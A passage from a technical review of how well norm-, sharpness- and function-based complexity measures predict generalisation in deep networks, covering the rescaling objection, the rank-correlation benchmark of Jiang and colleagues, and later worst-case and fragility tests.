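The parameter norm is 1² + 2² + 3² + 1² = 15. There are two paths, so the path norm is 1² × 3² + 2² × 1² = 13. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes the weights to 10, 20, 0.3 and 0.1 but leaves the output the same for every x.

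| Quantity | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Parameter norm | 15 | 500.1 |
| Product of squared spectral norms | 50 | 50 |
| Path norm | 13 | 13 |
| Worst loss if each weight can change by 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.0925 |
| Worst loss if each weight can change by 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |

The network is now about 19 times sharper by the fixed-size test, because each small second-layer weight multiplies a signal that is ten times larger than before. The PAC-Bayes measure that uses the parameter norm changes even more. Keeping the average loss the same requires shrinking σ² by a factor of about 33, and the parameter norm grows by the same factor, so the measure's main term becomes over 1,000 times larger. Gradient noise can also change, since gradients become ten times larger for the second layer and ten times smaller for the first.

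The spectral product is unchanged only because the example rescales a whole layer. Multiplying just the weight into the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 also preserves the function and the path norm of 13, but raises the spectral product from 50 to about 113.

#### How general the objection is

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily large curvature. In deep networks, they can often make the curvature large in many directions at once. For a sharpness test that allows weight changes up to a fixed size, they shrink the first layer until a change of that size can set all the layer's weights to zero. In the four-weight example, when the first-layer weights are 0.001 and 0.002, changes of at most 0.002 per weight can set both to zero, which raises the loss from 0 to 25.

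Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. This definition fails in the opposite way. Rescaling can continue without limit, so the region has infinite volume and every minimum is infinitely flat.

Dinh and colleagues couldn't construct a similar counterexample for sharpness in random slices, which Keskar and colleagues had also measured, except in networks with weight normalisation. These networks store each weight vector as a length and a separate direction. Multiplying the numbers that store the direction by 1,000 doesn't change the function, but it makes the loss look much flatter in those numbers.

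A related problem affects measures of sensitivity to the input. Halving every pixel value and doubling the first layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the Jacobian norm. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the input format in advance, just as they can fix a way of scaling the weights.

Despite this objection, sharpness may still be informative for trained networks, because training doesn't choose a scaling at random. Dinh and colleagues themselves note that the minima standard training finds tend to be flatter when they generalise well.

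### Replies to the objection

The last row of the table shows the simplest reply. If each weight can change by a fixed percentage, large weights receive large changes and small weights receive small ones, so the rescaling cancels out. *ASAM* (2021) calls this kind of measure adaptive sharpness:

max L(w + u) − L(w), with ‖u/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where one divides each change by the size of its weight. *SAMSON* (2022) describes the effect on the search region, which changes from a sphere to an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions of the larger weights. The name can mislead, because the 2026 benchmark uses "adaptive sharpness" for something else. It tries several search radii, divides each rise in loss by the radius and keeps the largest result, without scaling the changes to individual weights.

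The versions that Jiang and colleagues use are not perfectly invariant to rescaling, because they add 0.001 to the permitted change so that weights near zero can move. This makes little difference to a weight of 0.1, but if rescaling shrinks a weight to 0.001, the addition alone lets it change by 100%. The full magnitude-aware bounds are not invariant either, since they compare each weight with the average over the whole network. The test region of Keskar and colleagues depends on |wᵢ| + 1, so it only partly adjusts to rescaling. In the four-weight example with ε = 0.001, rescaling raises the Keskar sharpness almost sixfold.

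Batch normalisation needs a separate correction, because multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged even if the next layer isn't adjusted. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues first merge the normalisation into the preceding weights, so that the measures use the weights that act on the signal.

#### Measuring distance by the effect on the network

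Measuring weight changes as percentages handles rescaling, but not every other way of rewriting a network's weights without changing its function. A more general solution is to measure a small change in the weights by how much it alters the predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) does this with the Fisher information, and proves that the resulting sharpness stays the same under any smooth rewriting of the weights that preserves the function.

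Dinh and colleagues had already considered a distance of this kind and pointed out that it is zero along the directions in which rescaling moves the weights, because the function doesn't change. Anyone who divides by this distance has to decide how to treat those directions.

In *Monge SAM*, Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025) instead derive their distance from the shape of the loss surface. They use it in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions by computing each update at weights shifted to increase the loss. Their version doesn't depend on how the weights are parameterised, and it needs about as much computation as ordinary SAM.

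#### Invariance is not enough

A measure that passes the rescaling test may still predict generalisation badly. The path norm is unaffected by rescaling, yet Zhang and Louis found that it can change greatly after small adjustments to training. *SAMSON* describes adaptive sharpness as correlating better with generalisation than ordinary sharpness does, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation for another new definition of sharpness. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concludes that even invariant sharpness is a poor indicator of generalisation in modern networks. It found clear positive correlations within restricted groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with particular kinds of data augmentation. These correlations disappeared when it compared all the networks together, and they were much weaker for vision transformers.

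In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) study whether flat solutions generalise in two-layer ReLU networks. They prove that flat solutions do generalise in some settings. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and training methods that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In a third group of settings, such bad flat solutions exist but the same methods still find good ones, so flatness alone cannot explain their success.

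## Comparing many measures with rank correlations

The first evidence for most weight-based measures came from a few networks that differed in one respect. Keskar and colleagues, for example, varied only the batch size. Jiang and colleagues varied seven training settings, computed 40 measures for every network, and checked how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap.

They considered two other ways to judge a measure. One is to prove that it bounds the error, but almost all such bounds are vacuous. The other is to add the measure to the loss as a penalty and see whether networks then generalise better. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the penalty might make training harder, or the optimiser might already keep the measure low without it. A success can also be misleading, and Cheng and colleagues point out that weight decay often improves test performance even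 though the parameter norm it penalises is not always a reliable way to compare trained networks.

### Training the networks

Settings that people choose before training are called hyperparameters. Jiang and colleagues gave each of seven hyperparameters three values:

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout (the share of units switched off at random in each training step) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
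| Learning rate | Three for each optimiser, such as 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1 for SGD |
| Weight decay | Three for each optimiser, such as 0, 0.0001 and 0.0005 for SGD |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels |

The researchers trained a network with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10 until its training loss reached 0.01, and discarded the few (under 5%) that never reached it. They computed the measures and the generalisation gap for each remaining network. They repeated the experiment five times, and once more on photographs of house numbers, for a total of over 10,000 networks.

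### Kendall's tau

A useful measure should put networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Kendall's tau scores this by comparing every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher complexity also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Depth | Dropout | Gap | Complexity |
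|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shallow | no | 20 points | 50 |
| B | shallow | yes | 15 points | 60 |
| C | deep | no | 12 points | 10 |
| D | deep | yes | 8 points | 20 |

A has a larger gap than B but a lower complexity, so the gap and complexity rankings order this pair differently. The same is true of C and D. The rankings order the other four pairs the same way, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

A τ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A tie counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.33 means it ranks about two pairs in three correctly. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists two advantages of τ: it indicates how accurately a measure would select between models, and a negative value reveals an inverse relationship.

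### Varying one hyperparameter at a time

In the example, the complexity measure correctly predicts the effect of depth but always gets the effect of dropout wrong. The overall τ is still positive because four of the six pairs differ in depth, which affects the measure more than dropout does.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and orders equally deep networks at random. Its overall τ in their experiment would be 0.362, about as high as that of some of the best real measures, although it contains no information about the other six hyperparameters.

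They therefore also calculated τ separately for small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. For dropout, a group consists of three networks with dropout of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and identical settings otherwise. There are 3⁶ = 729 such groups, and the average of their τ values is ψ for dropout. The final score is the average over all seven hyperparameters:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7.

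In the four-network example, ψ is 1 for depth and −1 for dropout, so Ψ is 0. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of only 0.11, because it is no better than guessing for six of the seven hyperparameters and its ψ for each of those is about zero.

### The scores

These are the results for some of the main measures on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Ψ | Overall τ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on the product of spectral norms | −0.434 | −0.537 |
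| Distance from initialisation | −0.341 | −0.263 |
| Parameter count | −0.154 | −0.175 |
| Parameter norm | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| Output entropy (negated) | 0.124 | 0.148 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.292 | 0.311 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.373 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.360 | 0.293 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| *Oracle with noise of 0.02* | *0.487* | *0.714* |

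The PAC-Bayes and worst-case sharpness measures here are the versions that include the parameter norm. The oracle, included for comparison, ranks networks by their true gaps after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 (2 percentage points). Magnitude-aware sharpness beat the oracle on Ψ but was far behind it on overall τ. Networks that differ in one hyperparameter often have similar gaps, so a little noise easily changes their order. The gaps differ more across the whole collection, so the same noise changes the order less.

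A Ψ of 0.516 means that a measure ranks about three pairs in four correctly. The standard deviation of Ψ over the five repetitions was below 0.01 for every measure except gradient noise, so random variation between training runs can't explain differences as large as those in the table.

The parameter count has a negative score because deeper and wider networks had smaller gaps. The bound based on spectral norms scored even lower, and the product of squared spectral norms, without the bound's other terms, scored −0.482. Jiang and colleagues call the bound's failure surprising, since it comes from a proof. The failure doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees only that the error stays below a limit. That limit can rise from one network to the next while the error falls.

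One norm-based measure does about as well as worst-case sharpness and takes far less computation. It replaces each layer's spectral norm with its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and corrects the product for depth. Its Ψ is 0.378 and its overall τ is 0.418.

How well a sharpness measure predicts generalisation also depends on the formula built around the sharpness value. Magnitude-aware sharpness uses only α′, the largest percentage change the weights can tolerate. Jiang and colleagues put the same α′ into a full bound that includes the distance from initialisation, and that bound had a Ψ of −0.541, the lowest in the study. The bound grows with network size, but the larger networks generalised better.

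The parameter norm added little to the two sharpness-based bounds. Without it, worst-case sharpness scored 0.406 instead of 0.398, and PAC-Bayes scored 0.346 instead of 0.360.

The main results give a Ψ of 0.121 for the inverse margin, but the appendix gives −0.121 for what appears to be the same measure. The positive sign is more plausible because the paper describes margins and output entropy as closely related and reports that larger margins went with better generalisation.

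The main findings also held for images of house numbers, where magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.517 and the spectral bound scored −0.329. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the same coefficients to networks for medical images. Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did best.

### Results for each hyperparameter

Ψ is itself an average, so it can hide a measure that works for most hyperparameters and fails for one. Here are the separate ψ values:

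| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimiser | Weight decay | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.26 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Parameter count | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Output entropy (negated) | 0.35 | −0.53 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.22 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
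| PAC-Bayes | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Worst-case sharpness has the second-highest Ψ in this table, but it usually misranks networks that differ only in dropout. In these pairs, the network it rated as sharper had the smaller generalisation gap about 68% of the time. The measure includes the parameter norm, which tends to rise with dropout, but the norm isn't the main cause, since ψ for dropout is still −0.33 without it. Scaling the permitted change in each weight to the weight's size raises ψ to 0.15, so this magnitude-aware version ranks the pairs correctly only about 57% of the time.

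The distance from initialisation is even more inconsistent, with a ψ of 0.53 for depth and −0.83 for dropout. According to some theories, networks that stay close to their starting weights should generalise better, but weight decay might hide this effect by pulling weights towards zero instead. So Jiang and colleagues looked only at networks trained without weight decay, and the correlation was still negative.

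Correcting the spectral product for depth raises its overall τ from −0.559 to 0.102 and its Ψ from −0.482 to −0.223. Its ψ for depth changes from −0.91 to 0.91, but ψ stays the same for the other six hyperparameters because the correction doesn't change the order of equally deep networks. The Fisher-Rao norm, by contrast, has a positive ψ for every hyperparameter except depth, where it is −0.55.

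These failures matter to anyone choosing the value of a particular hyperparameter, and Dziugaite and colleagues later criticised averaged scores for hiding them.

#### Rules of thumb as a baseline

Jiang and colleagues also tested the usual rules about each hyperparameter, for example that more dropout, deeper networks and smaller batches reduce the generalisation gap. The ψ values for these rules were 0.97 for dropout, 0.91 for depth, about 0.73 for both weight decay and learning rate, 0.65 for batch size, 0.17 for width and −0.06 for the optimiser. Their average is 0.59, so a score that added up the seven rules, without using any trained weights, would have a higher Ψ than any of the 40 measures.

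Such a score is a useful comparison for the 0.516. Most of these hyperparameters affect the gap in a predictable direction, so a measure can do well by reflecting their values. The score would not explain why the networks generalise, though, and it would not help with a new kind of hyperparameter.

### The conditional mutual information test

A measure may correlate with the generalisation gap only because the same hyperparameter affects both. For example, smaller batches might lower both sharpness and the gap, even if sharpness has no effect on generalisation. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by holding hyperparameters fixed and checking whether the measure still carried information about the gap.

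The test again uses pairs of networks. Mutual information measures how much knowing which network has the higher complexity reduces uncertainty about which has the larger generalisation gap. Dividing it by the original uncertainty gives a score from 0 to 1.

Conditioning on batch size means sorting the pairs by the batch sizes of their two networks, calculating the mutual information within each group, and averaging the results. If batch size were the only reason for the correlation, little or no information would remain within the groups. Jiang and colleagues repeated this for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and kept the lowest score:

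K(μ) = min over S of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S).

Here V_μ records which network has the higher complexity, V_g records which has the larger gap, I is the mutual information, H is the uncertainty, and S is the set of fixed hyperparameters. The approach comes from a method for finding causal relationships, which treats two quantities as directly connected only if no choice of S makes them independent.

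Magnitude-aware sharpness ranks about 74% of all pairs correctly, which removes 17% of the uncertainty. This falls to 11% when the least favourable hyperparameter is fixed, and to 5.4% when the least favourable two are fixed. With two fixed in the same way, path norm removes 2.4%, worst-case sharpness 2.2% and output entropy 0.7%. The parameter count removes none, because it is the same for all networks of the same depth and width. The oracle with noise of 0.02 still removes 16%.

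The spectral bound that uses the distance from initialisation has the highest score of the 40 measures, 5.6%, but its Ψ is −0.508. The score is based on mutual information, which ignores the direction of a relationship, so a measure can score high even if it consistently ranks networks in the wrong order.

The test also can't prove that a measure causes good generalisation. A positive score shows only that the correlation isn't entirely due to one or two of the seven hyperparameters. The test can't fix all seven, because no uncertainty about the gap would remain to explain. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two because of the computation involved, and they describe their methods as a small step towards finding causes.

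### Why training has to stop at the same loss

Many experiments train every network for the same number of passes through the data. Jiang and colleagues found that this distorts comparisons between measures, because some networks learn faster and fit the training set more closely by the end. The training loss alone can then predict much of the difference in generalisation, so any measure that correlates with the loss looks like a better predictor than it is.

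They preferred the loss to the training error as a stopping rule because the error fluctuates more during training and can't be used to distinguish between networks once it reaches zero. They also left out data augmentation. Many networks trained with it never reached a loss of 0.01, and since augmentation improves generalisation, a measure could have scored well just by correlating with its use.

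The networks' true training losses still varied somewhat around 0.01. Frequent evaluation on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they estimated the loss from 100 random batches. Even these small differences gave the final training loss a Ψ of 0.147, higher than the 0.124 for output entropy. The score for output entropy is therefore weak evidence that it measures anything beyond how closely a network fits its training data.

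Which measure scores highest also depends on how long the networks train. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training earlier, at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the Ψ of magnitude-aware sharpness fell from 0.516 to 0.256, and path norm had the highest score, 0.345.

Sharpness is particularly sensitive to training time. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits until it made no training errors, after 140 passes through the data, and then trained it for another 1,000 passes. Its sharpness kept falling, although its predictions no longer changed. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in sharpness just because one trained for longer.

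### Random labels as a source of variation

Replacing training labels with random ones is an easy way to get networks with very different generalisation gaps. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) calls it a very popular way to assess generalisation bounds. Neyshabur and colleagues used it to argue that sharpness works as a complexity measure only when combined with a norm. In their experiments, sharpness alone couldn't account for the difference in generalisation between networks trained on true and random labels, but at the same sharpness, the networks trained on random labels had larger norms.

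Jiang and colleagues consider random-label tests misleading because they change the data artificially, whereas in practice people want to compare networks trained on the same labels. When the share of random labels varies, as in Arpit and colleagues' noise experiments, any measure that rises with that share will also correlate with the generalisation gap. The product of spectral norms passes the random-label test, yet its Ψ is negative.

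The contrast is also unusually large. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) compares two networks that both fit CIFAR-10 perfectly. The one trained on true labels has a generalisation error of 12.9%, and the one trained on random labels 89.7%. A measure that detects this 77-point difference may still miss a difference of two or three points, so the test is more useful for rejecting measures than for confirming them. In the same experiment, ordinary margins hardly distinguished the two networks, but margins rescaled by how much the network's internal features vary did.

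Random labels can change what a measure means. Leave-one-out error, for example, is the average error on each training example when the network is trained on all the others. If some labels are random, the measure partly tests whether a network can predict random labels, which is impossible. The 2022 paper therefore derives a corrected formula, which compares the predictions of networks trained on the corrupted labels with the true labels.

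### Function-based and weight-based measures in the same test

The 40 measures don't include Lempel-Ziv complexity, Boolean expression size or the critical sample ratio (CSR). No published study appears to rank any of the three alongside weight-based measures. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a strong correlation between CSR and the error of the functions that fit a training set, but they didn't compare CSR with norms or sharpness. Lempel-Ziv complexity and expression size would be difficult to include because computing them requires a full truth table.

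Jiang and colleagues tested a few measures that depend on a network's outputs rather than directly on its weights. Output entropy, margins and the training loss all had low scores. The input gradient norm, a relative of the Jacobian norm, did much better. It appears only in the appendix, with an average Ψ of 0.337 over the five repetitions, compared with 0.298 for path norm and 0.398 for worst-case sharpness. Its ψ was positive for all seven hyperparameters, including dropout. It also kept 4.3% of the mutual information in the conditional test, almost twice as much as worst-case sharpness. Its Ψ was only 0.217 on house numbers, so it isn't consistently strong, but its results are the study's best evidence that sensitivity to the input can compete with measures computed from weights.

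#### The size of the outputs

Cheng and colleagues compared the function norm, a function-based measure, with three weight-based measures. To compute the function norm, they run a network on a fixed set of images, subtract each image's average raw score from its raw scores, square the results, add them up and take the square root.

They used each measure together with sharpness, without combining the two into one number. They looked only at pairs in which one network was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network nevertheless had the larger gap. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. These results use a form of sharpness that changes each weight at random, typically by about half its size:

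| Measure used with sharpness | ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | Four architectures pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Parameter norm | 3.4% | 29.9% |
| Path norm | 5.1% | 36.8% |
| Product of spectral norms | 4.4% | 28.2% |

All four measures did well for a single architecture, but only the function norm still did well when the comparison included different architectures. The size of the weight changes also mattered. For the parameter norm in the first column, replacing these changes with the curvature of the loss right at the trained weights raised the share of wrong predictions from 3.4% to 49.5%.

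Cheng and colleagues suggest that Jiang and colleagues' scores of 0.360 and 0.398 were low partly because a fixed formula combined sharpness and norm into one number. They may be right, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A τ of 0.398 means that about 30% of all pairs were ranked wrongly, whereas the percentages in the table exclude every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, and those pairs are probably harder to rank.

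Cheng and colleagues define the gap as a difference in loss, so the function norm may also partly measure overconfidence. Output variation on raw scores may have done the same for Forouzesh and colleagues. The function norm also failed for one architecture, a WideResNet without batch normalisation, where about 31% of the predictions were wrong.

#### The shape of the outputs between images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how much a network's output bends as one image gradually blends into another. They fit a polynomial to the outputs along the way and compute its effective degree,

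Σ |cₖ| × k,

where cₖ is the coefficient of the term of degree k. If the coefficients for degrees 1 and 3 are 1 and 0.5 and the other coefficients are zero apart from the constant, the effective degree is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. They average this over many pairs of images. Doubling all the outputs would double the result, so they also use a version that divides by the sum of the coefficients' sizes.

Across ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of hyperparameters, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the generalisation gap, higher than sharpness or adaptive sharpness. The parameter norm correlated negatively with the gap. For a larger model fine-tuned on ImageNet with blended training images, effective degree correlated positively with the gap, while both kinds of sharpness correlated negatively.

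The 0.94 is an ordinary linear correlation, so it can't be compared with a τ or a Ψ. With so few configurations and no separate results for each hyperparameter, one or two influential settings could explain much of it. The paper also reports the best result among several versions of each measure, which makes all the correlations look somewhat stronger than they would if the version had been chosen in advance.

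Their other experiment avoids some of these problems. They added effective degree to the loss as a penalty when training a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose from 87.8% to 90.8%. This version also used the true labels at both ends of each path, but accuracy still reached 90.0% without them. Two training methods that reduce sharpness left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 87.9%.

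#### The probability of the learned function

Zhang, Reid and colleagues compared sharpness with P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the same function as the trained network. Unlike the marginal likelihood, P(f) can differ between two networks that fit the same training set. The researchers identified each function by the labels it assigns to the training and test images, so the measure uses the test images but not their true labels.

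The experiments used a small fully connected network, trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of cars and cats, and ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs. The logarithm of P(f) followed test accuracy closely in all three cases, while the relationship between sharpness and test accuracy was much more scattered. Switching the fully connected network from SGD to Adam removed most of the relationship with sharpness but left the one with P(f) almost unchanged.

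However, they varied test accuracy by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data, so the comparison has much the same weakness as tests with random labels. Changing the optimiser had little effect on accuracy in these experiments. The results therefore show that P(f) detects the damage from wrong labels more reliably than sharpness does, but not that it can rank networks that differ only in their hyperparameters.

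## Looking for failures that averages hide

Jiang and colleagues averaged each measure's score over hundreds of small groups of networks, so a measure with a good average could still be wrong every time under certain conditions. Two later studies looked for such conditions. Dziugaite and colleagues searched thousands of comparisons for the ones where each measure did worst. Zhang and Louis altered training in ways that barely affected test error and checked whether the measures also stayed roughly the same.

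### The worst-case test

Dziugaite and colleagues trained convolutional networks with five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes (from 6,250 to 50,000 images) and two image collections (CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers). For each of the 1,000 combinations, they trained ten networks with different random seeds. They discarded about 300 of the 10,000 networks because these did not fit the training data closely enough.

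They then compared combinations that differ in a single hyperparameter, for example two blocks of layers against three. With ten networks on each side, every comparison contains 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs for which a measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap:

sign-error = average of ½ × (1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)).

Here G and G′ are the gaps of the two networks, C and C′ are their complexity values, and sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A correctly ranked pair adds 0 to the average and a wrongly ranked pair adds 1. If the measure gives both networks the same value, the pair adds ½, so a constant measure does as well as guessing.

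Jiang and colleagues' Ψ is the same kind of average on a different scale. Dziugaite and colleagues instead judged each measure by its highest sign-error across all comparisons. If a measure is always right in 95 comparisons and always wrong in five, its average sign-error is only 5%, but its maximum is 100%.

The experiment has 16,000 comparisons, counting each one in both directions, which gives 1.6 million pairs of networks. The researchers used these pairs to test 24 measures, mostly the norms, margins and PAC-Bayes quantities from the earlier study.

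#### Removing differences that may be noise

A test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of a network's error, so the better of two similar networks can come out worse by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues used a standard inequality to calculate how confident one can be that the measured order of two networks is correct. They dropped every pair with a confidence of 50% or less, which by their formula means errors less than about 2 percentage points apart, and gave more weight to pairs with larger differences. They dropped a whole comparison if the remaining weight was less than the equivalent of 12 equally weighted pairs.

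The inequality is conservative, so the filter also removes many real differences. For two networks with errors near 20%, sampling noise in the difference is typically only about 0.6 points. Filtering lowered the average sign-error of many measures, as expected if noise had been making them look worse, but had no visible effect on the maximum sign-error.

### Where the measures failed

Every one of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 100% in at least one comparison. How often they failed depended on the hyperparameter.

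Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the generalisation gap. The researchers compute each measure as √(μ/m), where m is the number of training examples, so a measure rises with more data if μ grows faster than m. For example, if μ rises from 100 to 250 while the training set doubles from 25,000 to 50,000 images, √(μ/m) rises from 0.063 to 0.071. Some measures based on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms did rise with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Their average sign-errors were low, so averaging would probably have hidden this failure.

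Depth comparisons were much harder. Many measures got most of them wrong, and only a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. The magnitude-aware measure of flatness, 1/σ′², worked well when depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On house numbers alone, path norm got every depth comparison right.

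In the CIFAR-10 results, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than guessing on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues found a ψ of 0.93 for path norm. Most of their networks used dropout, while the networks here used neither dropout nor weight decay, so how well a measure predicts the effect of depth seems to depend on the other training settings.

For width, only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter. All the networks had far more weights than they needed, so making them wider hardly changed the gap. Every measure had a maximum sign-error close to 100% on the remaining comparisons. These failures are real, but they come from the unusual 8% of cases where width clearly changed the gap.

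Norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the other measures did. This is a little surprising, given how strongly the learning rate affects norms in Zhang and Louis's experiments.

### Is the worst case too harsh?

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by the cases where it does worst. They accept that a useful theory can have a limited scope, but someone who claims that small norms explain good generalisation should be able to say when this holds, and a single clear failure within that scope counts against the claim.

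The maximum has problems as a score, though. It never falls as researchers add comparisons, so a measure can look better after 100 comparisons than after 16,000. It also gives all 24 measures the same score, although some fail rarely and others fail most of the time.

Some of the worst results could also be due to chance. With ten networks on each side, an uninformative measure would rank all 100 pairs wrongly only about once in 185,000 comparisons. But a comparison can pass the filter with as few as 12 usable pairs. If these came from three networks on one side and four on the other, the chance of ranking all 12 wrongly would be 1 in 35.

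Chance can't fully explain the failures, because they follow a pattern. On house numbers, the PAC-Bayes measure that includes the parameter norm had a sign-error above 1% in only ten depth comparisons, all involving very wide networks trained with low learning rates on the smallest training set. This pattern is more useful than the maximum itself, because researchers can use it to decide where to look for what the theory leaves out.

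A milder test in the paper combines all comparisons that make the same change, such as from two blocks to three, regardless of the other hyperparameters. In this test, magnitude-aware flatness and path norm divided by the margin had maximum sign-errors well below 100%. In another test, the researchers converted each measure into a predicted gap, using the same straight-line formula for all networks. Even in the worst case, many measures predicted the gap better than a constant guess did. PAC-Bayes flatness and path norm were again among the best, so the 24 measures are not equally bad.

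I would use the maximum to find failures and something like the 90th percentile, which the paper also reports, to compare measures. A person tuning a network can tolerate a measure that fails in one comparison out of 50, though a theorist may not.

### Changing training without changing test error

Zhang and Louis looked at the kind of pairs that the noise filter removes, in which the two networks have similar errors. Small changes to the optimiser or learning rate often leave a network's test error almost unchanged, and a measure of whatever drives generalisation should then stay roughly constant too. They call a measure fragile if it doesn't.

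Their main example is path norm, which is unaffected by rescaling layers and did fairly well in both large comparisons. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, with three slightly different training set-ups:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Typical size of path norm | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily |
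| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1 | changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1 million | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error was similar in all three cases. Someone who compares only networks trained in the same way could ignore a difference in scale, but not the change in direction, because more data reduced test error in every case. The results also fit path norm's weak rank correlations for learning rate and optimiser in Jiang and colleagues' study.

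Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation based on linear regression. If a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one it finds. In earlier work they showed that, as the amount of data increases, the same norm can keep growing or level off, depending on which solution the method finds. Changing the optimiser may have a similar effect on ResNet-50, but they haven't proved this for deep networks.

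The same kind of reversal occurred when the share of wrong labels varied. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share of wrong labels rose. With a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with the share of wrong labels, which is the right direction. Whether path norm passes the random-label test therefore depends on the learning rate.

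#### Drift after the network has fitted its data

Path norm also keeps changing after training accuracy reaches 100%. With SGD, ResNet-50 reached this point after about 27 passes through Fashion-MNIST, and path norm then slowly declined from around 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network took about 114 passes, and path norm kept rising afterwards. It rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the whole run. Test error stayed on a similar scale in both cases.

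This is probably because the loss can still fall after the network gets every training label right, since larger raw scores make it more confident. Zhang and Louis think that Adam increases the growth in these scores while SGD with momentum restrains it. The parameter norm and the distance from initialisation also kept rising under Adam and levelled off under SGD, while the inverse margin stabilised under both.

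#### A score for instability

To compare many measures, they trained three network designs on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They took all pairs of networks with the same design and dataset whose test errors were within 1 percentage point, and calculated the typical factor by which each measure differed. Their score is the median of |ln C − ln C′|, which the last column converts into a factor:

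| Measure | Score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.2 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.238 | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes with parameter norm | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |
| Product of spectral norms, corrected for depth | 0.857 | 2.4 |

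Random seeds account for some of the variation, but subtracting their effect didn't lower most of the scores, so changes in the training settings are mainly responsible.

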